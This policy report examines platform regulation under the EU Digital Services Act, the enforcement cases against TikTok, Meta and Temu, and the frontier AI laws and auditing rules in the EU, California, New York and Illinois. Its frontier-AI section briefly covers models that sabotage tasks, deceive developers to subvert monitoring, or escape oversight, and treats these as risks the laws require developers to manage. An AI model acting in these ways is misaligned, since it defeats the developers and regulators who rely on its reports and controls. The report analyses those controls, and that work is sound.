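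### Risk reports as compelled speech

American legislators can't simply copy the British method of requiring written risk assessments. California tried with its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022. Before offering a new service or feature that children were likely to use, a company had to write a report on its risks, including whether the design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content. The company then had to plan how to reduce those risks and give the report to the state attorney general on request.

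NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued, and a federal judge blocked the law in September 2023. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the block on the reports. The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, and the court reasoned that the reports would force companies to give opinions on what is harmful to children, a contested question, and to act as censors for the state. California therefore had to show that no less restrictive measure would serve its purpose, and the court thought the state could have educated parents or encouraged voluntary filters instead. The court sent the rest of the law back to the lower court, which blocked the whole law again in March 2025, and California appealed.

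In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit also blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. The two rulings make it risky for an American state to demand any report in which a company has to judge lawful content.

But in its ruling on the design code, the Ninth Circuit objected to the subject of the reports and suggested that a duty to report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. A state could ask how many minors opened an app between midnight and 5 a.m., how long they stayed, and how those figures changed when the company tested a version without autoplay. The company could answer with numbers, without giving an opinion about any post. Courts are generally more tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products, though companies would probably still sue.

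Plaintiffs in design cases try to blame only things a company could change without removing posts, namely infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the absence of warnings. This approach worked with Judge Kuhl and in the states' case, and the Ninth Circuit accepted a version of it in September 2025. It allowed California to enforce most of a law restricting personalised feeds for minors, but blocked the provision on hiding like counts because it depended on what the display communicated. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports complaints that the attorneys general had won concessions that would be unconstitutional if a law or court imposed them. The complaint has a basis at least on like counts, which Meta agreed to hide although a court had stopped California from ordering it to.

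Critics also argue that design can't be separated from content, because people scroll all night only if the content interests them. The argument has some force against claims about ranking, since choosing which post comes next is close to what an editor does. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a feed that applies a platform's own content standards as expression, but left open whether a feed that responds only to user behaviour is also expression. A platform that optimises purely for engagement may therefore have less protection than one that ranks by editorial values. The critics' argument is much weaker against claims about notifications at two in the morning, which interrupt sleep regardless of their content.

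### What the duty reaches, and when

K.G.M. didn't need a statute that mentioned infinite scroll. A general duty has an advantage over a list like the one in Adam's Law, California's statute on chatbots for children, because it covers features no legislator has imagined. If a company introduces one next year, people injured by it can sue under the principle Donoghue relied on in 1932. That principle could also cover a chatbot that makes isolated users dependent, and a court would ask what the developer knew or should have known about them.

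Enforcing a duty of care after an injury is slow. The attorneys general began investigating Meta in 2021 and obtained design changes in 2026, by which time a child who was ten at the start was about fifteen. A supervised duty should be faster, because the regulator needn't wait for an injury. But Ofcom had to write codes and consult on them before it could enforce anything, and its power over children's safety began almost two years after the Act became law.

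Foreseeability sets another limit. If a company didn't foresee a harm and no reasonable company would have, the first people to suffer it have no claim. Once someone documents the harm, it becomes foreseeable in later cases, which is why internal research played such a large part in Los Angeles. As under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, this could discourage companies from doing the research, because a plaintiff will find it hard to prove what research that was never done would have found. A regulator could help with little effort by sending companies published evidence of a new harm and recording the date. After that, none of them could plausibly say it hadn't foreseen the harm.

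The duty also protects only people who can show an injury of their own. When Polish parties made their posts angrier to suit Facebook's ranking, millions of people may have had a slightly worse political debate, but no single voter could have proved damage in court. The Online Safety Act mostly shares this limit, since it defines harm as physical or psychological harm to individuals. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further, because it lists effects on civic discourse and elections among the risks that large platforms must assess.

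## How have the EU's risk assessments and audits worked?

Under the DSA, each platform assesses those risks itself, then hires a firm to audit its compliance. The European Commission can investigate whether the platform has done enough. Companies published the first audits in late 2024 and the second in late 2025, and were still publishing the third in early December 2026. The auditors have found many faults in complaint procedures and transparency reports, but have established much less about whether feeds harm their users.

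### The yearly cycle

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission decides which services qualify. In August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and, as a search engine, ChatGPT, according to the law professor Steve Peers in *Digital Services Act* (2026). The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, so ChatGPT's first risk assessment is due around the end of 2026.

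1. Under Article 34, the company assesses its systemic risks every year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The Act lists illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must consider how its recommender system influences each risk.
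2. Under Article 35, it takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it has found.
3. Under Article 37, it pays an independent firm to audit its compliance with these and its other duties under the Act. It must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises.
4. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The company has one month to adopt them or explain in writing why it won't.
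5. Within three months of receiving the audit report, the company publishes it together with the risk assessment. It may remove confidential information first.

Article 40 lets outsiders check the results. Regulators can demand the data they need to monitor compliance and require the company to explain how its algorithms work. Researchers can apply for non-public data to study systemic risks. A national authority checks that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work and can keep the data secure. The company can ask the authority to amend a request if it doesn't hold the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

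The detailed rules for these researchers took effect only on 29 October 2025, after the period that the 2025 audits covered. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) notes that companies had received no such requests by then. Some auditors excluded these duties as not applicable, while others gave mostly positive opinions on procedures that nobody had yet used.

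Researchers' older right to collect public data has already led to disputes. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had made collecting such data too difficult. Two months later it fined X €120 million, partly for the same reason.

### What the auditor certifies

For each duty, the auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative. A 2023 Commission regulation requires the auditor to reach this opinion with "reasonable assurance", a financial auditing term for high but not absolute confidence. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion has to explain why.

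A positive opinion on Article 34 means the auditor is highly confident that the company assessed its risks diligently during the year under audit. The risks themselves may still be high. An accountant who gives the same level of assurance about a firm's sales can check invoices against detailed accounting standards. No comparable standard specifies how many teenagers a platform must survey, or for how long, for its assessment to count as diligent.

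Auditors use two main methods. In control-based testing, they examine the company's own checks, for example whether a manager signed off every change to the complaints system. In substantive testing, they examine the results directly, for example by timing the replies to a sample of complaints. KPMG found that auditors often combined the two, and that some reports didn't specify which method the auditor used for each duty.

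A single negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. An audit covers dozens of duties, so even a company that complies with most of them will probably fail overall. If each duty had an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, a service with 30 duties would have a

1 − 0.94³⁰ ≈ 84%

chance of at least one. Real negative conclusions cluster on particular services, but the calculation shows why a headline about failed audits conveys little. A platform can fail because its complaint notices arrive late or because its feed endangers children, and the overall opinion is the same.

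### The results so far

The table gives KPMG's figures for the two completed rounds.

| | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Conclusions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the 2024 round, Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion on any duty. In 2025, the pornography site Stripchat received a positive overall opinion and Snapchat received a positive one with comments, while the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, and the pornography site XNXX had not published their audits by December 2025.

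Most of the auditors are large accounting or consulting firms. In the first round, EY audited the services of Google and Meta, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, a much smaller company that specialises in testing AI systems, audited Wikipedia. KPMG has a commercial interest because it sells advice on complying with the Act, but readers can check its counts against the published reports.

Auditors were much less certain about the risk articles than about the rest of the Act. In 2025 their conclusions on the main duty in Article 34 were fully positive for 32% of services, positive with comments for 45% and negative for 5%, and they reached no conclusion for 18%. The figures for Article 35 were similar, at 30%, 43%, 9% and 17%. Excluding services with no conclusion, under 40% received a fully positive conclusion on each duty, compared with 79% across all duties.

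The comments mostly concerned paperwork. In 2024 auditors complained that companies had no formal process for assessing risks. By 2025 most companies had one, and auditors asked them to keep better records of how they assessed new products and to add measurable checks on whether their safeguards worked. KPMG attributes the large number of comments partly to the broad and subjective wording of the two articles.

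Audit results were better for the duties specific to recommender systems. In 2024 auditors gave negative conclusions on up to a quarter of services for some of these duties, and in 2025 they gave none. But the duties, set out in Articles 27 and 38, require a platform to describe its ranking's main parameters in plain language, to let users change them where it offers a choice, and to offer at least one feed without profiling. A platform can do all of this while its default feed shows a depressed teenager one sad video after another. That risk comes under Articles 34 and 35, where auditors were least able to reach a clear conclusion.

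Nobody can yet count the audit opinions in the 2026 round because some reports are still missing. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Generative AI, which most companies rated as an emerging threat a year earlier, now appears throughout their assessments. Google added risks to people who use AI to think about suicide and people who form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Scott and Jahangir also warn that the documents don't establish whether companies keep their users safe.

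### The independence of hired auditors

The company chooses the firm that audits it, pays the fee and can hire a different one the next year, so a strict auditor may lose a client. Article 37 limits this risk by banning fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor also must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for the next 12. No firm may audit the same company under the Act for more than ten years in a row.

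Auditors gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion in 2025, which suggests that they don't simply please their clients. Scott and Jahangir describe how Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI Consulting, its auditor, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running.

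However, a negative opinion does not automatically lead to a fine, and a company may decline an auditor's recommendation if it gives reasons, so auditors can be strict without much risk to the client. They can also be strict about duties that are easy to check while staying cautious about vague ones. In 2025, they gave 43% of services a negative conclusion on the duty to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported, but only 5% on the duty to assess systemic risks.

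Some auditors also declined to judge companies that the Commission was already investigating. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because there were so many open investigations. In the same situation, X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion, although it had given no negative conclusion on any individual duty. Auditors have a reason to wait, because the regulator has evidence they may not see and may soon contradict their findings. But waiting leaves the public without an independent opinion on some of the services that worry the regulator most.

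### Missing benchmarks

Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of any service in 2025. A site run by a charity is unlikely to have become the least compliant of 23 services in a year. The change may be partly due to how the conclusions were counted. Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied that conclusion to every duty within the article, so one negative conclusion could count several times. Auditors may also interpret the same article differently. Either way, the figures aren't a reliable ranking of platforms.

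The Commission has started to supply benchmarks. For example, its guidelines on minors recommend that platforms switch off minors' location sharing and camera access by default, and state that asking users for their age is not enough. The guidelines aren't binding, but in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Compact expects auditors to use them as a yardstick from 2026. Compact also expects the 2026 audits to cover an EU code of conduct on disinformation for the companies that have signed it. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national regulators, publishes an annual report on systemic risks. According to MLex's *Online platforms adopting safety features for minors in EU, advisory group says* (2026), the Board lists changes to terms and conditions, content moderation, and blurring or warning labels among the most common techniques for protecting minors.

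If an auditor treats common measures as the standard, a platform can pass by doing what its competitors do, whether or not those measures work. A benchmark for results, such as the maximum acceptable share of minors who use an app after midnight, would be more useful, but the Commission has not set one.

### Risks that the company leaves out

The company also decides what its assessment covers. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used X's chatbot, Grok, to undress and sexualise real people, including children, in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) counts at least 23,000 sexual images of children that users generated and spread on X. Vergnolle concludes from how X and Grok fit together that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, which Article 34 also covers. Yet none of the three annual reports that Vergnolle discusses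 assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of such images as low risk.

An auditor is well placed to notice such a gap, because it can compare the risk assessment with a list of the company's products. But X's 2025 audit contained no negative conclusion on any duty. The auditor could hardly have predicted the scandal, which broke later, but Grok had been available on X since 2023, and the duty is to look for risks before they cause harm. In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledged that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that it mostly treated the problem as one of images made elsewhere.

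The same question will arise with ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated as a search engine. If OpenAI assessed only the search function, it could leave out the emotional dependence that can develop in ordinary conversation.

### When the Commission tests the results

Critics mainly complain that auditors and companies check procedures instead of effects. The Commission's best reply is its case against Temu, which ended in a €200 million fine in May 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys* reports that Temu had based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online retail instead of evidence from its own service. The Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site and test them. A very high percentage of the phone chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to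 high risks, such as detachable parts that could suffocate a child.

Temu said that the fine was disproportionate and that the decision concerned its first assessment, which no longer reflected its systems (Jahangir, *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*, 2026). In October the Commission accepted an action plan that requires Temu to use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its steps reduce the risk (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026).

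A month later the Commission preliminarily found that Temu's safeguards were inadequate too. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu's moderation mainly checked the information in a listing rather than the product's safety. Temu also penalised individual shops, so a trader could keep selling through another.

The Commission can therefore examine effects as well as paperwork. Chargers are easy to assess, though, because engineers agree on how to test them and what counts as failure. For a feed, the regulator first has to decide what counts as failure.

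### TikTok's rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings about the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's For You feed, in which the feed shows a user more and more videos on one theme. The Commission was concerned about themes such as sadness, isolation and body image. Someone who watches a few weight-loss videos to the end will be shown more, because the system treats watching as a sign of interest. *TikTok's algorithms deemed dangerous to mental health of EU users* (2026), an account of the findings by the news agency Report, lists anxiety, dissatisfaction with one's body and worsening eating disorders as possible harms. The Commission concluded that TikTok had not adequately assessed or effectively reduced this risk.

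*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, in which the company calls the problem "Concentrated Content". TikTok accepts in the assessment that its recommendations may narrow what people see, and that repeatedly watching similar videos may harm well-being even if every video follows its rules.

TikTok then placed the problem in a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", along with extended use, comparing oneself with others and dangerous challenges. It described separately how the risks arise for minors and for adults, but gave the whole category a single set of ratings. It rated severity "Medium-High" and probability "Likely", for an overall risk of "Medium-High", which it lowered to "Medium" after accounting for its safeguards.

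A single rating for so many risks can fall when only one of them does. If TikTok became better at removing videos of dangerous stunts, the category might deserve a lower rating even though the risk from rabbit holes had not changed. The rating would also hide any difference in risk between a 14-year-old and a 40-year-old.

TikTok's main safeguard against rabbit holes is a set of "dispersion" models, which try to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. These models apply to permitted videos, since TikTok removes those that break its rules. Yet TikTok supported the lower rating partly by citing its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, removal figures can't show whether users still receive a series of permitted videos on the same theme.

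If TikTok's feed drew on 1,000 videos about extreme dieting, 20 of which broke the rules, perfect moderation would remove all 20, and TikTok could truthfully report a removal rate of 100%. A girl who had been getting 50 of these videos a day could still get 49, or all 50 if the feed replaced the missing one. Meta cited a similar figure in December 2026, when the Commission preliminarily found that it had underestimated the risk of scam advertisements. According to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*, Meta replied that it had taken down more than 159 million of them. A reader can't judge that number without knowing how many people saw the ones that remained.

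TikTok doesn't state how much repetition its dispersion models allow, only that it adjusts the limit based on "the latest information". It offers users tools to change their feeds, but Isola notes that TikTok measured how many people used the tools, not whether their feeds changed.

### Evidence that would have answered the question

TikTok would first have had to define a rabbit hole numerically, for instance as more than 10 videos on one sensitive theme among 50 consecutive recommendations. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but the company could have reported results for several. It could then have produced the following evidence from its own records.

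1. For a random sample of accounts, how often the feed crossed the threshold and for how long, with separate figures for minors and adults.
2. What the feed recommended in the days after a user first lingered on such a video, including whether the videos became more extreme and whether the user stayed longer.
3. An experiment that randomly assigned some accounts to stronger dispersion and compared their feeds with everyone else's. Strengthening the safeguard for one group would be more ethical than switching it off for another.
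4. How many similar videos people received after they pressed "not interested".
5. A survey of mood and body image in both groups of the experiment.

The company would have to publish the extremes as well as the averages, because an average can hide a serious problem, as it can with chatbots that harm only a few of their users. Outsiders could check some of these figures by having test accounts linger on sad videos while a program recorded the feed, or by collecting feeds donated by volunteers. Vetted researchers could use Article 40 to request anonymised sequences of recommendations, including those on phones, which browser extensions can't record. An auditor with access to TikTok's data could have asked for the same sequences and withheld a positive opinion until it received them.

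### Changing the signals

The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos, rely more on what users explicitly say they want, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. It also found that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed, because the system gives viewing time priority over that choice.

A simplified ranking shows how this can happen. Each video gets one point for every 10 seconds the system expects a user to watch, and loses one point if she has pressed "not interested" on similar videos. Suppose she has pressed it on dieting videos but usually watches them for 40 seconds, and usually watches cooking videos for 20. The dieting video scores 4 − 1 = 3 and the cooking video 2, so the dieting video comes first even though she has asked not to see it. Without viewing time, the dieting video scores −1 and the cooking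 video 0, so the order reverses.

Removing viewing time from TikTok's recommendation system wouldn't end rabbit holes by itself. The system would still use likes, comments and shares, and Facebook's ranking favoured angry posts largely because it gave so much weight to comments and reshares. Many people never like, comment or share, so TikTok would know less about what they enjoy. Someone with an eating disorder might also ask for dieting videos. Regular testing may therefore be the most important proposal, because it would show whether the other changes had worked, provided that TikTok measured sequences of videos and not only time spent.

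TikTok rejected the findings. A spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform's architecture", and that users have direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The company could settle whether users have that control by publishing how feeds change after people use the controls. It might also argue that no law or guideline states how much repetition is too much. That would be a reasonable defence against the claim that its safeguards are too weak, but a poor one against the claim that it never properly measured the risk.

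### The addictive-design cases

While the rabbit-hole findings concern what the feed recommends, the Commission's preliminary findings of February 2026 concern features that keep people watching whatever the subject, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) faults TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use. It also criticises TikTok's safeguards, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Daher's *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings* (2026).

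In July 2026 the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram. The Next Web's *The EU says autoplay and infinite scroll are illegal* (2026) reports that the Commission told Meta to switch off both features by default. The Commission has provisionally concluded that these companies failed to assess and reduce the risks from the features. It hasn't ruled that the features are illegal in themselves, so the article's headline is overstated. A platform with good evidence that its version of infinite scroll does no harm could in principle keep it.

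The Commission's own evidence of harm is also open to question. Its public notice on TikTok's design cited scientific research showing that such features may lead to compulsive behaviour, but did not give a measurement of how much TikTok's features increase compulsive use. The Commission had earlier criticised Temu for relying on general information about its industry. It can answer that the duty to measure falls on the platform, and that it also examined TikTok's internal data and interviewed experts on addiction. But an experiment on TikTok's own users would put it in a safer position if it had to defend a redesign order in court.

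Hired auditors made little visible contribution to these cases. The Commission's notice on TikTok doesn't list the audit reports among its evidence. KPMG found only one negative conclusion in 2025 under the DSA's rule against manipulative design. It concerned an unnamed platform with infinite scroll and time-limited offers.

The table shows where the main cases stood on 5 December 2026.

| Company | Subject | Latest step |
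|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, February 2026 |
| TikTok | Minors' accounts | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
| TikTok | Rabbit holes | Preliminary findings, November 2026 |
| Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
| Meta | Tools for reporting illegal content | Binding commitments, November 2026 |
| Temu | Risk assessment | Fine of €200 million, May 2026 |
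| Temu | Measures against illegal products | Preliminary findings, November 2026 |

The Commission's findings about addictive design and rabbit holes are all still preliminary. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can order changes and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In Temu's first case, about ten months passed between the preliminary findings and the fine. At that pace, a decision on TikTok's addictive design would come around the end of 2026.

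A company can also avoid a decision by offering commitments that the Commission makes binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* describes how Meta did this for its reporting tools, agreeing to let people report illegal content within two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Anyone can check compliance by counting the clicks. If TikTok offered to make its feed more varied, the commitment would also need a number, such as the largest share of consecutive videos that may concern one sensitive theme.

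## What must developers of the most capable AI models show?

OpenAI must assess the risks of ChatGPT's search service under the DSA, but separate laws cover the model behind it. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier" models, the most capable ones. These laws mostly concern disasters, such as someone using a model to build a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. All four make developers explain how they manage these risks, but only Illinois makes them hire an independent auditor every year.

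### Four laws and their dates

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations carries this risk. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The Commission could enforce them only from a year later, when it gained the power to demand information, access to a model or its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

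California set the pattern for the three American laws with SB 53. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. The Illinois law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An equally capable model trained below that computing threshold would fall outside all three.

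| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Developer must produce | Tests and risk assessments | Public safety framework; report on each new model | Public safety framework; report on each new model | Public safety framework; report on each new model; yearly audit |
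| Main recipient in government | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Routine outside check | Outside evaluators, for those who follow the Code of Practice | None | None | Independent auditor |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

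The Illinois Senate's engrossed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a 2028 start date only for the framework and the audit. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection should therefore start when the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although National Law Review puts them in 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

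### The EU's Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details the EU duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. A provider that follows the Code takes these steps before releasing a model.

1. It writes a framework that defines measurable tiers for each risk and describes the safeguards that each tier requires.
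2. It lists the systemic risks the model could pose. Every provider must include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the model.
3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.
4. It decides, with a safety margin, whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.
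5. It sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision in detail and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The company must therefore make the case for safety, but it also chooses the tiers and makes the first judgment. The Model Report gives the AI Office some way to check that judgment. For each relevant test, the company must include at least five random samples of what the model received and produced, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples will usually reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If the model behaved strangely in 1% of a test's transcripts, five samples would have only about a 5% chance of including one of them.

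Outside evaluators must also test the model before release. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article, describes two exemptions, for a model that is similarly safe to another that already complies and for a provider that can't find a qualified evaluator. The second could become a large loophole while evaluators are scarce. After release, providers must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, which is far better access than a public chat window allows. Providers may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

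According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), some people read the Act and the Code as implying a need for independent auditors. The Code's evaluators have a narrower job than auditors would, because they test a model but don't check whether the whole company kept its promises.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois auditor has that wider job. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds nothing like it in California or New York law. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and may not have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. The developer must show the auditor all reasonably necessary materials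 without redactions, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Only the attorney general can sue over violations.

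A federal law might replace this arrangement. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would require independent audits under a single national standard. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules that it judged at least equivalent to its own.

### Whose standard does the auditor apply?

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has written, followed and published a safety framework, as the Act requires. The developer writes the framework itself, so the audit mostly tests whether the company kept its own promises.

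Suppose company A promises not to release any model that sabotages its task in more than 1% of tests, then releases one that did so in 2%. Company B promises only to "take sabotage results into account". It holds a meeting about a model that sabotaged its task in 20% of tests, then releases it. Company A fails the audit and company B passes, even though company A made the more useful promise and has the safer model.

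The Act requires frameworks to cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds and uses outside assessors, but it doesn't set the level of any threshold. Its defenders could argue that publication lets customers and rivals compare companies' promises, and that legislators can't choose sensible numbers for a technology that changes every few months. The second point is a good reason for legislators not to set the levels themselves, but an agency could set and update them. Until one does, an auditor has no grounds for failing company B.

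The auditor also doesn't have to examine the model, run tests, or look for a learned objective, though its right to "reasonably necessary" materials might extend to test results or even to the model itself.

The audit covers only catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If a companion chatbot contributed to 1,000 suicides in a year, each death would presumably be a separate incident, so the risk would not count as catastrophic. The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider, because it includes foreseeable harm to public health and to society as a whole.

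### The provisions closest to learned objectives

The Code of Practice comes closest to examining what a model has learned to pursue. Providers must test for risks from a model's "propensities", meaning what it tends to do, as well as from its capabilities. They must include open-ended tests designed to reveal unexpected behaviour. The Model Report must describe both the model's propensities and how the provider intends it to behave, including its standing instructions. The AI Office can therefore compare the model's intended behaviour with its tendencies, as an audit of learned objectives must.

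The Code also requires providers to disclose the limits of their safeguards. Its example is training on examples of bad behaviour that makes later misbehaviour harder to spot, the danger that Kutasov and colleagues found in training to the test. But providers must define their risk tiers by capabilities and may leave out propensities. A provider could find a worrying propensity, describe it accurately and release the model anyway, if the risk was still acceptable under its tiers and other criteria.

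The American laws mostly apply to a model's tendencies only after something has gone wrong. In Illinois, a developer must report within 72 hours if a model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. This duty applies only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer would probably not have to report a model that hid a small mistake from it, although small deceptions might be the best early warning of larger ones.

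The Illinois framework must also cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight while the developer uses it internally. By default, the developer must send the state a summary of such risks every three months. An auditor would check whether the company had followed its procedures for handling this risk, but would not have to establish whether any model was trying to escape oversight.

### California's rules for auditors

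California doesn't require developers of frontier models to undergo audits, but it has begun to regulate auditors. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Under one of them, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This would include the child-safety audits that California requires for companion chatbots.

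Registered auditors may not have a relationship with the company that would impair their independence, and they may not audit their own work. They can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company on the subject of the audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards, but the final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes for a job later still has a reason to be lenient. Auditors must disclose material gaps in the evidence or access they had. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence and reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

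The other law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a voluntary higher rank of auditor, the independent verification organisation, which nobody is required to hire. To qualify, an auditor must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing ways to measure them.

To give developers a strong reason to volunteer, an early version of SB 813 would have made certification a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The next version would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, though an injured person could try to rebut this. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Mondaq finds the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favour. But if the developer ignores a deficiency listed by the auditor,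 an injured person can use the report to show that the harm was foreseeable.

Removing the defence weakens the incentive to hire an auditor, but it was the right choice. An earlier draft would have had auditors test whether the model met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Lawmakers replaced this with a test of internal controls. A company shouldn't escape liability for a dangerous model just because it had adequate internal controls.

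Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to speed up the work. They must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the date the register opens. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing verification organisations inside frontier companies and on creating a government-verified "kill switch" for their models.

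### Who will do the auditing?

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative committee that AB 1405 was premature because no objective standards existed for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, told the same committee that businesses could not function without audited financial statements.

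Ellerveld's comparison with financial auditing supports having auditors eventually, but financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply. Bennett is right that a register alone creates neither skill nor standards. However, few people will train for a profession without clients, and the mandate creates them. The Illinois deadline is only about a year away, so the first audits will probably be weak, and they will do the most damage if readers mistake them for strong ones.

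Grading audits by strength could help readers judge how far to trust their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose.

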